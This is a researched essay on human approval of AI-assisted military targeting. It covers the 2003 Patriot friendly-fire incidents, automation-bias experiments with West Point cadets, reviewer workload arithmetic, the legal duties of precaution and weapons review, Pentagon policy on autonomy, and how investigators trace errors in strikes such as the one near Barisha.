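Patriot is an American air-defence system that fires at aircraft and missiles. In 2003 its computers classified each object by its flight path and other characteristics, including whether it answered a friend-or-foe signal. The control station displayed these classifications as icons, according to MIT Technology Review. Programmers wrote the criteria, so what happened is evidence about people's trust in a machine's classifications, not about the accuracy of machine learning.

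Early on 23 March, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A symbol on a Patriot crew's screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, was coming straight at them. They sent a friend-or-foe signal and got no answer. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). They fired and hit the Tornado, killing both airmen.

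The British inquiry found several contributory causes. The classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq was likely to have, and were broad enough to fit a descending aircraft. The Tornado's transponder had a fault that the aircrew didn't know about. The Patriot crew had not loaded one set of identification codes, and their communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so they knew little about what else was in the air. The Ministry of Defence concluded that if the Patriot crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

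American commanders then ordered Patriot units to keep their launchers on standby. The system could still track and classify targets automatically, but nobody could fire until a crew returned a launcher to "ready". The order was meant to give commanders a second look at each target.

Human approval failed to prevent a Patriot interceptor from hitting a U.S. Navy F/A-18 on 2 April 2003, killing the pilot. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) attributes the launch to a false ballistic missile track caused by electromagnetic interference. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, in which Patriot fires unless an operator stops it, so the order had the effect of an order to fire. The interceptor found no ballistic missile, but its seeker detected the jet. In Central Command's summary, according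 to a press report reposted by the AI Incident Database, two batteries mistook the jet itself for a missile, seconds apart. Their agreement may have looked like confirmation, but it was weak evidence if the same fault misled both.

### What the Patriot reviews found

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the coalition flew about 41,000 aircraft sorties while Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles, more than 4,000 friendly flights per missile. As with a detector searching for rare launchers, even a very low error rate could produce deadly mistakes.

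According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), operators had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to keep track of aircraft.

John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, led a separate review of the crews' performance. Hawley (2007) explains in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that earlier tests had shown that the software misclassified objects, but crews did not learn this in training. Army investigators criticised the training for its "rote drills". Hawley puts much of the responsibility on designers, trainers and commanders, since the crews did what the Army had taught them.

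The Defense Science Board still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused damage or deaths. But two of the 11 engagements by American units hit friendly aircraft.

After the second shooting, the U.S. Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask, so the restriction in effect took Patriot out of the war. No more ballistic missiles came, so the coalition never found out what harm the extra check would have done.

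### Friend-or-foe experiments with the public and cadets

Horowitz and Kahn tested a similar decision on 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Britain, China and Russia. Participants had to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile.

Participants did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds and part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, they received advice after answering and could change their answer. The researchers described the source of the advice as either an AI or a human analyst. They randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

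People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Those with a little more relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their understanding. They considered the public a fair stand-in for the junior military staff who would identify aircraft, because they saw no reason for the two groups to perform differently.

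Kahn and colleagues tested that assumption in the 2026 study. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. For the main analysis they used the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could see enough to work out the right answer.

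| Measure | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Rounds analysed | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Did not switch when the AI's advice was right | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| Estimated chance of following wrong advice, after adjustment | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The last row is higher than the third because it covers only rounds with wrong advice. It also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. On either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. They also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the source as well tested (8.5 per cent of the time, against 4.6 per cent under the other description). The description made little difference to how often the public changed their answers.

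The public's practice score is little better than chance. Someone who is guessing may reasonably accept advice, so some of the study's apparent automation bias may reflect difficulty with the task. Adjusting for practice scores reduces this problem but may not remove it.

The study's measure of aversion is less convincing. Kahn and colleagues count it as aversion when a participant doesn't switch answers after correct advice. The 236 cadets did five easy rounds each and received AI advice in about 44 per cent of them. That is about 519 rounds, almost exactly the number analysed, so the analysis seems to include rounds in which the cadet's first answer already agreed with the AI. A cadet who kept a correct answer after correct advice would then count as averse, and the 44 per cent figure for aversion probably greatly overstates how often cadets rejected good advice.

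The study also does not show that West Point's training caused the difference. The cadets volunteered, and they took the test three years after the public did, when AI tools were far more common. Knowledge and experience of AI did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice once the analysis separated cadets from the public. One of the three authors works at West Point.

In the experiment, no one's life depended on the answers, and participants saw only ten aircraft. About half of the advice was wrong, whereas staff might use a deployed tool for weeks without noticing an error. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission. Its results are encouraging about future officers, but they don't show how a tired targeting team would respond to a tool that is nearly always right.

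### Reports from people who approve targets

Manson interviewed an Army artillery targeter who at first distrusted the Maven Smart System but came to accept it. According to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), the targeter found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared, with little idea why the software had flagged them.

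This is one person's experience, and the account doesn't include how many targets he accepted or how many were wrong. Accepting a possible target may only have passed it on for further checks. But if the officers who made those checks assumed he had looked closely, an error could have passed through several approvals without anyone examining it.

In April 2024, the magazine +972 reported on Lavender, a system that searches data on suspected fighters. Unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine that Lavender proposed people in Gaza as targets and that they had spent about 20 seconds on each one. The Israeli military denied the account and said its analysts must examine each target independently.

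Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds to review each target were probably wrong. Citing later Washington Post reporting, they say Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. Without records of individual reviews, outsiders can't determine how long officers spent on each one.

Even if the 20-second figure is right, it doesn't prove automation bias. The officers may have trusted Lavender too much, or they may have doubted it but followed instructions to make only a brief check. Training them to be more sceptical would help in the first case, but in the second their commanders would have to change the procedure.

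### More targets, less time

This example is invented, but its volumes match the reported daily capacity of Maven before and after the Pentagon added language models. Twenty reviewers work 12 hours each, or 14,400 minutes in total. Software proposes targets, 10 per cent of which are wrong.

| | 1,000 candidates | 5,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes for each | 14.4 | 2.9 |
| Wrong candidates | 100 | 500 |
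| Share of errors caught | 80% | 40% |
| Errors that pass | 20 | 300 |

Five times as many candidates lead to 15 times as many undetected errors. If the reviewers still caught 80 per cent of the errors, 100 would pass instead of 300, so most of the increase comes from the reviewers having less time for each candidate. If they approve every correct candidate, the share of approved targets that are wrong rises from about 2 to about 6 per cent.

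The catch rates are assumptions. Reviewers might spot obvious errors in seconds, and 14 minutes may not be enough to catch a mistake like the one about Zemari Ahmadi, which went uncorrected through eight hours of drone video. But the example shows why knowing that a person approves every target is little help in judging safety without also knowing the number of targets and reviewers.

Decision aids can also give people more time to think. Suppose reviewers spent 10 of the original 14.4 minutes per candidate collecting images and reports, and 4.4 judging them. If software cuts the collecting to 1 minute, they have 13.4 minutes for judgement, provided the number of candidates stays at 1,000. At 5,000 candidates, they have only 1.9 minutes, less than before they had the software. They gain time for judgement only if there are fewer than about 2,670 candidates. Whether the aid leads to more careful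 decisions therefore depends on how many extra targets commanders ask for.

### Possible remedies

**Training** should include examples of the software failing, although it can't give operators more time to check. Since 2003, Patriot trainees have practised incidents like the two shootings and learned to question the system's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training had not become much longer, and that similar mistakes still happened in tests when events departed from the script. He doubts that people can stay alert through long periods when the automation works correctly. The general who asked him to investigate described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

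A forced check makes reviewers do some of the work themselves, such as recording their own identification before seeing the software's label or naming a piece of evidence that doesn't come from the software. According to Kahn and colleagues, research on automation bias supports designs that require independent verification, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. An independent check is impractical when the software's purpose is to search thousands of images, but staff could require one in the fix step, when only a few objects remain. An added check can still fail if the people involved misunderstand what the next command will do, as happened with the standby order for Patriot launchers.

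Showing users how uncertain the model is could help them spend their limited time on doubtful cases. The cadets' response to the descriptions of testing suggests that some users would pay attention to this information. But a displayed score can mislead, as it did with the experimental Air Force program, whose confidence scores stayed high while it was mostly wrong. It would help to show when the evidence was collected and whether the model has been tested in similar conditions.

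Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, go further and propose that the software's authority shrink automatically as uncertainty grows. They tried this in a simulated assessment of a strike's proportionality, but they chose the starting values themselves and had no human participants, so the simulation illustrates the idea but isn't evidence that it would work in a headquarters.

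The most direct remedy for overload is to limit how many candidates each reviewer receives. In the invented example, keeping 14.4 minutes for each of 5,000 candidates would take 100 reviewers instead of 20. With only 20 reviewers, a limit of 1,000 candidates would leave 4,000 unreviewed. Most of those would be genuine targets, and some might attack troops or civilians in the meantime. A limit does less harm when it applies to fixed targets, which can usually wait until the next day, and it leaves reviewers free for a launcher that will move in 20 minutes.

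### How to tell whether approval works

The share of recommendations that reviewers accept isn't enough to judge how well they review. If they accept 98 per cent, the software may be excellent or the reviewers may have stopped checking. A high rejection rate could reflect careful work, a poor tool or an aversion to the software.

A better test would plant known errors among the candidates in an exercise. Testers would assign reviewers at random to work with or without the aid, and give some of them five times as many candidates as others. They would count the errors caught, the good targets rejected and the minutes spent judging candidates rather than collecting information. The exercise should last for days, with an aid that is right often enough for people to start trusting it.

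If reviewers with the aid caught more of the planted errors, even at the higher volume, that would support the claim that software frees time for judgement. If they let through errors that the unaided group caught, automation bias would be the likelier explanation. If both groups got worse at the higher volume, the main problem would be workload, and commanders would need more reviewers or fewer targets.

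## Legal review of the strike and of the software

The strike review assesses a particular attack, such as a missile fired at a launcher beside a market. The weapons review assesses a weapon, means or method of warfare before a force uses it, and may limit its use. A crew can fire a lawful missile in an unlawful attack, so passing one review doesn't mean passing the other. Decision aids affect the strike review by changing how quickly staff can work. For the weapons review, the main question is whether lawyers have to examine such software at all.

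### Precautions when minutes remain

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out the precautions for an attack. Most of its duties fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must verify the target and limit civilian harm. They must also give an effective warning of an attack that may affect civilians, unless circumstances don't permit one. Circumstances usually don't permit a warning before a strike on a mobile launcher, because the crew would drive away.

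Several people may plan or decide on an attack in a dynamic engagement. The approving commander certainly does, and an operations officer who validates the target or chooses the weapon may too. A detector can supply evidence, but these people still have the duty to verify the target.

The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it. It accepts similar duties under customary law, the rules that states consistently follow because they regard them as binding. The Department of Defense explains its view of the law in its *Law of War Manual*, and in July 2023 it added a section on feasible precautions to verify targets. Caroline Krass, the department's general counsel at the time, wrote that the law still lets commanders act "at the speed of relevance", based on good-faith assessments of the information they have.

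NATO expects those who carry out an attack to rely on the facts available to them and on "those that they should reasonably have obtained". Suppose a launcher will leave in four minutes and the latest picture of the street is an hour old. Staff should get a new picture if a drone overhead can supply it in one minute, but this isn't feasible if the nearest drone needs ten.

That excuses the staff from obtaining the picture, but it doesn't make the attack lawful. They still need enough evidence that the vehicle is a launcher, and they still have to judge whether the expected harm is excessive. If an hour-old picture can't support both judgements and they have nothing better, they must not attack.

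Under Article 57, attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't a military objective or has special protection, or that the civilian harm may be excessive. When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that this duty applies only to people with the authority and practical ability to stop the attack. A pilot who sees a bus pull up beside the launcher can call off the attack. An analyst at another base may see the bus first but have no authority over the aircraft. In that case, software helps only if it gets the analyst's warning to the crew within seconds.

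In an armed conflict, these duties still apply when the attacker calls an urgent strike self-defence, as the cell did in Kabul. Belgium entered a reservation to NATO's 2021 doctrine because it thought one diagram understated how far the law of armed conflict applies in self-defence.

### The legal adviser

A legal adviser advises the commander, who remains responsible for the decision. NATO wants advisers involved from the start of the targeting process and expects them to ask for specific intelligence when they need it. It also requires formal records of decisions and the advice behind them. According to the American reservations to the NATO document, American doctrine requires intelligence staff, operations staff and a legal adviser to review targets.

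The legal check in the hypothetical launcher engagement took three minutes. In that time, an adviser can ask what evidence supports the identification, whether the rules of engagement allow the attack, and whether the approving officer has the authority to accept the estimated damage. An adviser who helped prepare an on-call plan the day before can use the three minutes to check what has changed since then.

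This work depends on having enough experienced lawyers who feel free to object. *The Dangers of Hegseth's "Warfighter" Ethos*, an opinion article from Homeland Security News Wire, criticises Hegseth for removing the military's most senior lawyers soon after he took office and for ordering an overhaul of its legal offices in March 2026. Hegseth told a Senate committee that "we follow the law and humans make decisions" (Lyngaas, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*). The dismissals may make other lawyers more cautious about objecting, though they don't show that any particular strike lacked legal advice.

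### Doubt about civilian status

Under the Protocol, attackers must treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. The same rule applies to objects normally used for civilian purposes, such as houses and schools.

The American position has changed. According to *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (van Coller, 2023), the Pentagon denied in the December 2016 edition of the manual that customary law contains a presumption of civilian status. The United States took the same position in its 2021 reservation to NATO's doctrine.

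The Pentagon reversed its position in 2023, and its manual now recognises a presumption that persons and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives, according to *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024). Krass described the presumption as a legal duty. No later revision appears to have been published, so the 2021 reservation probably does not reflect the current American view.

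The practical effect is less clear. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department’s Law of War*, calls the changes significant but confusing to apply. Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) notes that the Pentagon had long considered a presumption of civilian status operationally unwise and legally unnecessary. Critics worry that such a presumption may make troops hesitate when an enemy is disguised as a civilian. Without it, though, staff might attack a vehicle simply because nobody has shown that it is harmless.

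Neither the Protocol nor the manual sets a percentage for how sure an attacker must be. Britain declared in 1998 that the Protocol's rule on persons applies only when substantial doubt remains after an assessment, and that the rule doesn't override a commander's duty to protect troops. An attack can therefore be lawful despite some uncertainty.

A detector's alert rarely overcomes the presumption by itself. In the invented search for 20 launchers among 10,000 vehicles, only about 15 per cent of the first detector's alerts were right. Staff would need more evidence, such as a radar image, a picture of the raised missile or a report from troops nearby. If the window closes before they get it, the presumption means they shouldn't attack.

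### Whether faster software makes more precautions feasible

Feasibility depends on what is practically possible, so better tools can raise the standard. If a program can compare a target's coordinates with the no-strike list and recent satellite pictures in 30 seconds, staff with 20 minutes can no longer say they had no time for this check. In the invented engagement, software saved 6.5 minutes in finding and fixing the launcher, and an analyst could use some of that time to look again at the yard next door.

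Commanders may prefer to spend the time that software saves on attacking more targets. Lyngaas reports that General Michael Kurilla, who led Central Command during the 2025 bombing of Iran, said his headquarters had built a system to attack more than a thousand targets every 24 hours. The enemy decides when a launcher leaves, so an attacker can treat that deadline as one of the circumstances that determine which checks are feasible. But the attacker chooses its own daily total, so a commander who skips a feasible check to reach that total can't claim that the check was impossible.

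Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that the issue is how fast a force chooses to "run with scissors", or whether it can risk not doing so.

Speed can have military value of its own. A force that destroys an air-defence network in one night instead of a week may lose fewer pilots, and lawyers usually include military considerations when they decide which checks are feasible. But this justifies skipping a particular check only if doing it would have sacrificed something important, so the argument is weak when the target is a building that will still be there the next day.

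The wall separating the school in Minab from the naval compound had stood for about ten years or more when the school was struck, so the target itself allowed plenty of time to check newer images. Lyngaas reported in May 2026 that it was still unclear whether AI had played any part in the strike. Corn said investigators would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on the output of any AI system involved.

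A government's staffing also affects which checks are feasible. In early 2026, Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence by about 90 per cent and Central Command's civilian casualty team from ten people to one, according to a Politico report cited by Military Times. An overworked officer may have no time for a check that ten people could have done. If software is supposed to do the work of the staff who were cut, commanders need evidence that it performs the same checks.

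### Legal justifications written by software

Military Times wrote in March 2026 that Maven used Claude to rank targets, "drafting automated legal justifications for each strike along the way". It gave no source and didn't describe the drafts. A language model can produce such text from a target folder, but it is less clear whether staff used these drafts in the war with Iran, or whether a "justification" meant a legal argument or just a form with the rules of engagement and damage estimate filled in.

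A draft written by a language model could help a legal adviser by listing the evidence for the identification, dating each picture, quoting the relevant rule and pointing out, for example, a clinic 80 metres from the target. The adviser could then check these items instead of searching for them. Omissions would still be dangerous, as in any such summary.

Proportionality is harder to automate. Suppose analysts expect a strike on a launcher to kill four civilians. A commander may reasonably decide that this harm isn't excessive if the launcher is loaded and about to fire at a city, but the same four deaths may well be excessive if it is empty and on its way to a repair yard. The software would need information about what the commander expects to gain from the attack, which depends on the plan and on intelligence that may have arrived a minute ago.

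Even with complete information, no formula can determine how many civilian deaths a given military advantage justifies. A program can apply a ratio that somebody has chosen, but choosing the ratio is a legal and moral judgement. NATO leaves that judgement to the commander for each target, and a well-written draft is no substitute for it.

If staff ask a language model to justify a strike, it will probably produce a justification, even if the case is weak. They could instead ask it to list the strongest reasons against the strike and any missing evidence. Testers could also include unlawful targets in an exercise and count how often the model's drafts supported striking them.

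Drafts may also make the records less reliable. If an officer signs a page of reasons after reading only the last line, the record will make the decision look more careful than it was.

### Article 36 and decision aids

Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Britain has ratified the Protocol and must carry out this weapons review. The United States is not bound by Article 36, but Pentagon policy requires legal reviews of the weapons the department acquires.

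American lawyers ask three main questions about a weapon: whether its intended use is calculated to cause superfluous injury, whether it is inherently indiscriminate, and whether a specific rule bans it. These questions suit a new bullet or bomb. But a ranking program injures nobody directly and no treaty bans it, so lawyers who ask only these questions might approve it without finding out how often it mistakes a lorry for a launcher.

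The case for reviewing a decision aid under Article 36 has three premises:

- Article 36 covers more than weapons.
- Software that helps select targets is part of a means or method of warfare.
- Using the software could be unlawful in at least some circumstances.

The text supports the claim that Article 36 covers more than weapons, because the words "means or method" would otherwise add nothing.

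It is harder to say whether targeting software is part of a means or method of warfare, because the Protocol doesn't define either term. On a narrow reading, a means is equipment that applies force, and a method is a way of using that equipment. Maven would then need no weapons review, because it helps people plan an attack as a map or a telephone does. Supporters of this reading can fairly ask whether a broader duty to review would also cover the spreadsheets and weather forecasts that staff use to plan strikes.

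On a broader reading, lawyers would look at what the software does within the attack. Unlike a weather forecast, a ranked list of targets comes close to telling an officer which vehicle to destroy. The International Committee of the Red Cross's 2006 guide to weapons reviews includes in the review how a force will use a weapon under its doctrine and operating procedures. Under that approach, a procedure in which software proposes targets and an officer has 20 seconds to approve each one could count as a method of warfare, even if the software alone does not.

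Wood and colleagues write that one can rarely tell from a system alone whether its use is permissible, and that the context and the limits on its use usually matter more. This lends some support to examining the procedure.

People also disagree about whether using the software could be unlawful. Opponents of a review can say that a person approves each attack, so any unlawful strike results from that person's decision. But if a force attacks every vehicle that a detector labels a launcher, and the detector can't tell launchers from fuel lorries in snow, the attacks could be indiscriminate. A weapons review could allow the detector in deserts, where testers had shown that it worked, and forbid it in snow until they had tested it there.

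The narrow reading of the treaty is reasonable, and probably easier to defend for software that only displays information. The broader reading is more persuasive when staff routinely attack the targets the software recommends with little independent checking.

A software review is useful in practice whichever reading is right. A legal adviser who examines one target at a time may never notice that the program is wrong in one case out of ten, because each mistake looks isolated. Testers can find the error rate by running the program on many targets whose identity they already know. A government can require such testing as a matter of policy without deciding that the software is a weapon.

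### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is DoD Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", issued in January 2023. The directive requires that these weapons be designed so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to the use of force. The weapons must also be verified and realistically tested, and senior officials review certain ones. A working group gathers the information for those officials, Michael Horowitz told reporters when he was a Pentagon official, according to Breaking Defense. Horowitz later co-wrote the friend-or-foe study of West Point cadets.

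Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive doesn't explain what level of judgement is appropriate or who decides. It also noted that the Pentagon had replaced "shall" with "will" in this sentence, which could weaken the obligation. An official said the change only followed the department's style guide.

The directive covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Under its definition, a semi-autonomous weapon may point out possible targets to an operator or rank those the operator has selected, as long as the operator chooses what to attack. But it excludes autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", as well as categories such as cyber capabilities and unarmed platforms.

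The directive would therefore probably cover a detector built into an armed drone's targeting system, but not the same detector in Maven, which sends its results to a headquarters. Coverage depends more on where engineers install the model than on how much people rely on it. Even if an officer examined the drone's suggestion carefully and accepted Maven's without checking it, only the drone would have to meet the directive's testing rules.

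Some policy does apply to decision aids. Pentagon guidelines from 2020 call for appropriate levels of judgement in the use of AI generally, and a Pentagon official told Lyngaas that the operator and the chain of command are responsible for using any AI tool lawfully. Neither statement specifies how many errors a targeting tool may make or how long an officer must look at a target.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that told the Pentagon to rewrite the directive, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* puts the deadline in early September. The 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) favours updating the existing definitions over replacing them.

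The Pentagon approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine in April 2026 but didn't release it, according to *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times. The new edition describes current practice, in which a person initiates the action, and a future in which AI "initiates actions with human monitoring". It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them.

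If software initiated attacks while a person watched, it would no longer be a decision aid in the sense used here, and the exclusion for systems that aren't weapons would be much harder to defend. However, the passage concerns the future of targeting. In June 2026, the Pentagon said its planned tools for turning intelligence into options would not select or strike targets autonomously.

### British, NATO and Red Cross positions

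Britain's military policy calls for "appropriate human oversight" of AI, while a related Ministry of Defence document uses the phrase "meaningful human control", achieved through human involvement suited to the context. NATO's principles, revised in July 2024, require appropriate judgement and care, and clear human responsibility. The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares these wordings and adds that 42 states, not including Australia, advocated meaningful human control in a joint statement in September 2025.

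"Control" sounds stricter than "judgement" or "oversight", but none of these terms specifies how an officer should review a launcher in three minutes. A government could claim that a single approval button satisfies any of them. The terms become useful only when staff turn them into requirements, such as showing the officer the date of the image and providing a way to stop the attack.

Since 2021, the Red Cross has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and for limits on all others. It also says AI should support human decisions in war without replacing them. The September 2025 statement went to a group of government experts that meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The group was due to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. Its mandate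 covers lethal autonomous weapons, so even an agreement might leave out software that recommends targets for a person to approve.

### Updates, retraining and independent tests

A weapons review works best when the item reviewed stays the same afterwards. A bomb's explosive and fuse change little from year to year, but a detector can change quickly, as Maven's models did when suppliers retrained them for snow in Ukraine in 2022.

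An update can improve one measure of a detector's performance while making another worse. Suppose retraining raises its recall from 60 to 80 per cent but doubles its false-positive rate from 1 to 2 per cent. Among 10,000 vehicles, nearly all harmless, it would now wrongly flag about 200 instead of about 100. Reviewers who have assessed only the old version can't tell whether this trade-off is acceptable.

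Repeating the whole review after every update may be impractical. The Pentagon has told its lawyers to generally finish reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. If developers released a new targeting model every 14 days, a 10-day review would finish only four days before the next version arrived.

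Under the same directions, the services need not repeat a safety review for an identical system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. A similar rule for targeting models would have to define "material". New sensors, terrain or target types would obviously count, as would a drop in performance on a fixed set of test images. The software can become unreliable even without an update, for example if the enemy repaints its launchers, so staff would also have to monitor its results in the field.

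*Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) examined whether current rules would lead a Pentagon office to plan for such problems. It followed an imaginary targeting program through the planning phase of the software acquisition pathway, the Pentagon's standard process for buying software. The program combined images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator. The paper also took a conventional flight-planning program through the same steps for comparison.

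They rated the guidance "explicit" if it gave a direct instruction, "partial" if it was relevant but too vague to apply consistently, and "absent" if there was none.

| Subject | Rating for the targeting program | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and rights | Partial | No minimum standards for the origin, labelling and versions of data |
| Testing | Explicit | The detailed AI guidance is in supplementary documents |
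| Security and traceability | Partial | No required record linking each release to its data and model |
| Monitoring and updates | Partial | No clear thresholds for retraining or fresh approval |
| Human oversight | Partial | No required oversight plan or review point |

The Pentagon has general principles on human oversight, but the core instruction for the pathway doesn't require an office to show, before development begins, that an operator can override the software. Lugo and Davis warn that an office might therefore field a targeting tool without documented limits on its use, or treat a major change to the model as an ordinary software update. The conventional guidance was generally enough for the flight planner, whose calculations people could check against known inputs.

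One analyst, who had worked in defence acquisition, assigned all the study's ratings, and the documents date from November 2025 or earlier. The study examined written guidance for an imaginary program, and a careful office might do much better than the rules require, so the findings don't show that Maven lacks an override or that its engineers keep poor records.

The Pentagon has since issued an instruction on software, which took effect on 8 September 2026. Developers must keep a record of the AI models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. They must also have a person review AI-generated changes to functions critical for safety or security. The rules mainly concern code that developers write with AI. They may improve record-keeping, but they don't set a threshold for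 retraining a model that identifies tanks.

Guidance on testing also needs independent testers to carry it out. Congress created a separate Pentagon office for operational testing in 1983 so that the services wouldn't be the only judges of the weapons they wanted to buy. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office reduced to 46 people, about half its previous staff. A smaller office can still test well, but it will have less time to test software that changes every few weeks.

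A Senate committee's defence bill for 2027 would also create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own operational test authority, according to The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Under the Pentagon's plans, a single task force would handle operational testing, training and deployment of autonomous systems. Testers who work beside the users can find faults quickly, as the 18th Airborne Corps did with Maven, but they may also be under pressure to approve a system that their own organisation is waiting to deploy.

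## Investigating errors and assigning responsibility

When a strike kills the wrong people, investigators have to find out which step of the engagement went wrong before anyone can correct the fault or be held responsible for it. If staff used a decision aid, the fault may lie in the model, in old data, in what the screen displayed or in someone's judgement. Witnesses on the ground can't tell which of these was the cause, so investigators depend on the records that staff and software kept.

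### What an investigator needs

If a detector labels a fuel lorry as a launcher and a crew destroys it, investigators need the exact version of the model, because the supplier may have retrained it since. They can then run the same video through that version to see whether the mistake recurs. They also need the alert, with its time, label and score, and a copy of what the operator saw. A log of how long each person looked at the target would show whether anyone had a real chance to catch the error. Finally, they need the name of the officer who approved the attack and the information that officer received.

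With these records, they could separate faults that otherwise look identical:

| Finding in the invented case | Likely fault | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| The stored model again scores the lorry 0.97 for "launcher" | Training or testing | Developer, testers |
| The model scored it 0.55, but the screen displayed only a red box | Display | Developer, officers who accepted the design |
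| The operator saw the 0.55 and spent three seconds on it | Review | Operator, or the commander who set the workload |
| The operator noted "possibly a lorry", but the approver never received the note | Communication | Operations staff |
| The image was two months old | Data | Agency that supplied it |

Public information about what armed forces record is incomplete. NATO requires formal records of decisions and legal advice. The Maven Smart System carries nominations and approval requests between users, so it probably stores names and times. Public descriptions don't cover whether it also keeps scores, model versions or copies of users' screens.

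An American investigation of a strike in Somalia on 1 April 2018 gives a rare view of the records kept by the people involved. A journalist obtained it under the Freedom of Information Act for The Intercept's *Secret Pentagon Investigation Found No One at Fault in Drone Strike* (2023). A special operations task force had recorded live video of a pickup truck and logged each time an "ADM", or adult male, got in or out. The strike killed Luul Dahir Mohamed, aged 22, and her four-year-old daughter Mariam, whom the team had together mistaken for one adult male.

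The investigators found that some team members were inexperienced and that the team was confused about what it saw, yet concluded that it had followed standard procedures. The log recorded the team's mistake in detail, but the military declined to release the video that an outsider would need to check the log. No public evidence connects Maven with this strike, although the software had reportedly reached Somalia four months earlier.

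### The strike near Barisha, 2019

In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, two friends were driving a 35-year-old farm labourer named Barakat home from an olive press. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for Airwars, which records civilian harm in war, Shabibi (2026) reconstructs what happened next using Katrina Manson's book on Maven and Barakat's interviews with the American broadcaster NPR.

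Most American sensors were watching the compound. Maven's software detected the friends' vehicle, which human observers had missed, as it headed south through the village. The ground commander then called in an attack, and helicopters fired on the vehicle, killing Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand.

The American military rejected Barakat's claim that it had harmed civilians. After an investigation by NPR, the Pentagon opened a second review, but it never released the results.

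If this sequence is right, the alert probably helped cause the attack, since nobody else had noticed the vehicle. But the software may have correctly detected a vehicle, and someone then had to decide whether the men inside threatened the raid. The public account doesn't include the alert's label or score, or what else the commander knew. A commander with troops on the ground at night would have reason to worry about an unknown vehicle nearby, which explains the decision but doesn't establish that the men were fighters.

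The evidence that Maven played a part in the strike comes from one book, published almost seven years later. Until then, outsiders who investigated the strike had no reason to ask for the software's records.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia

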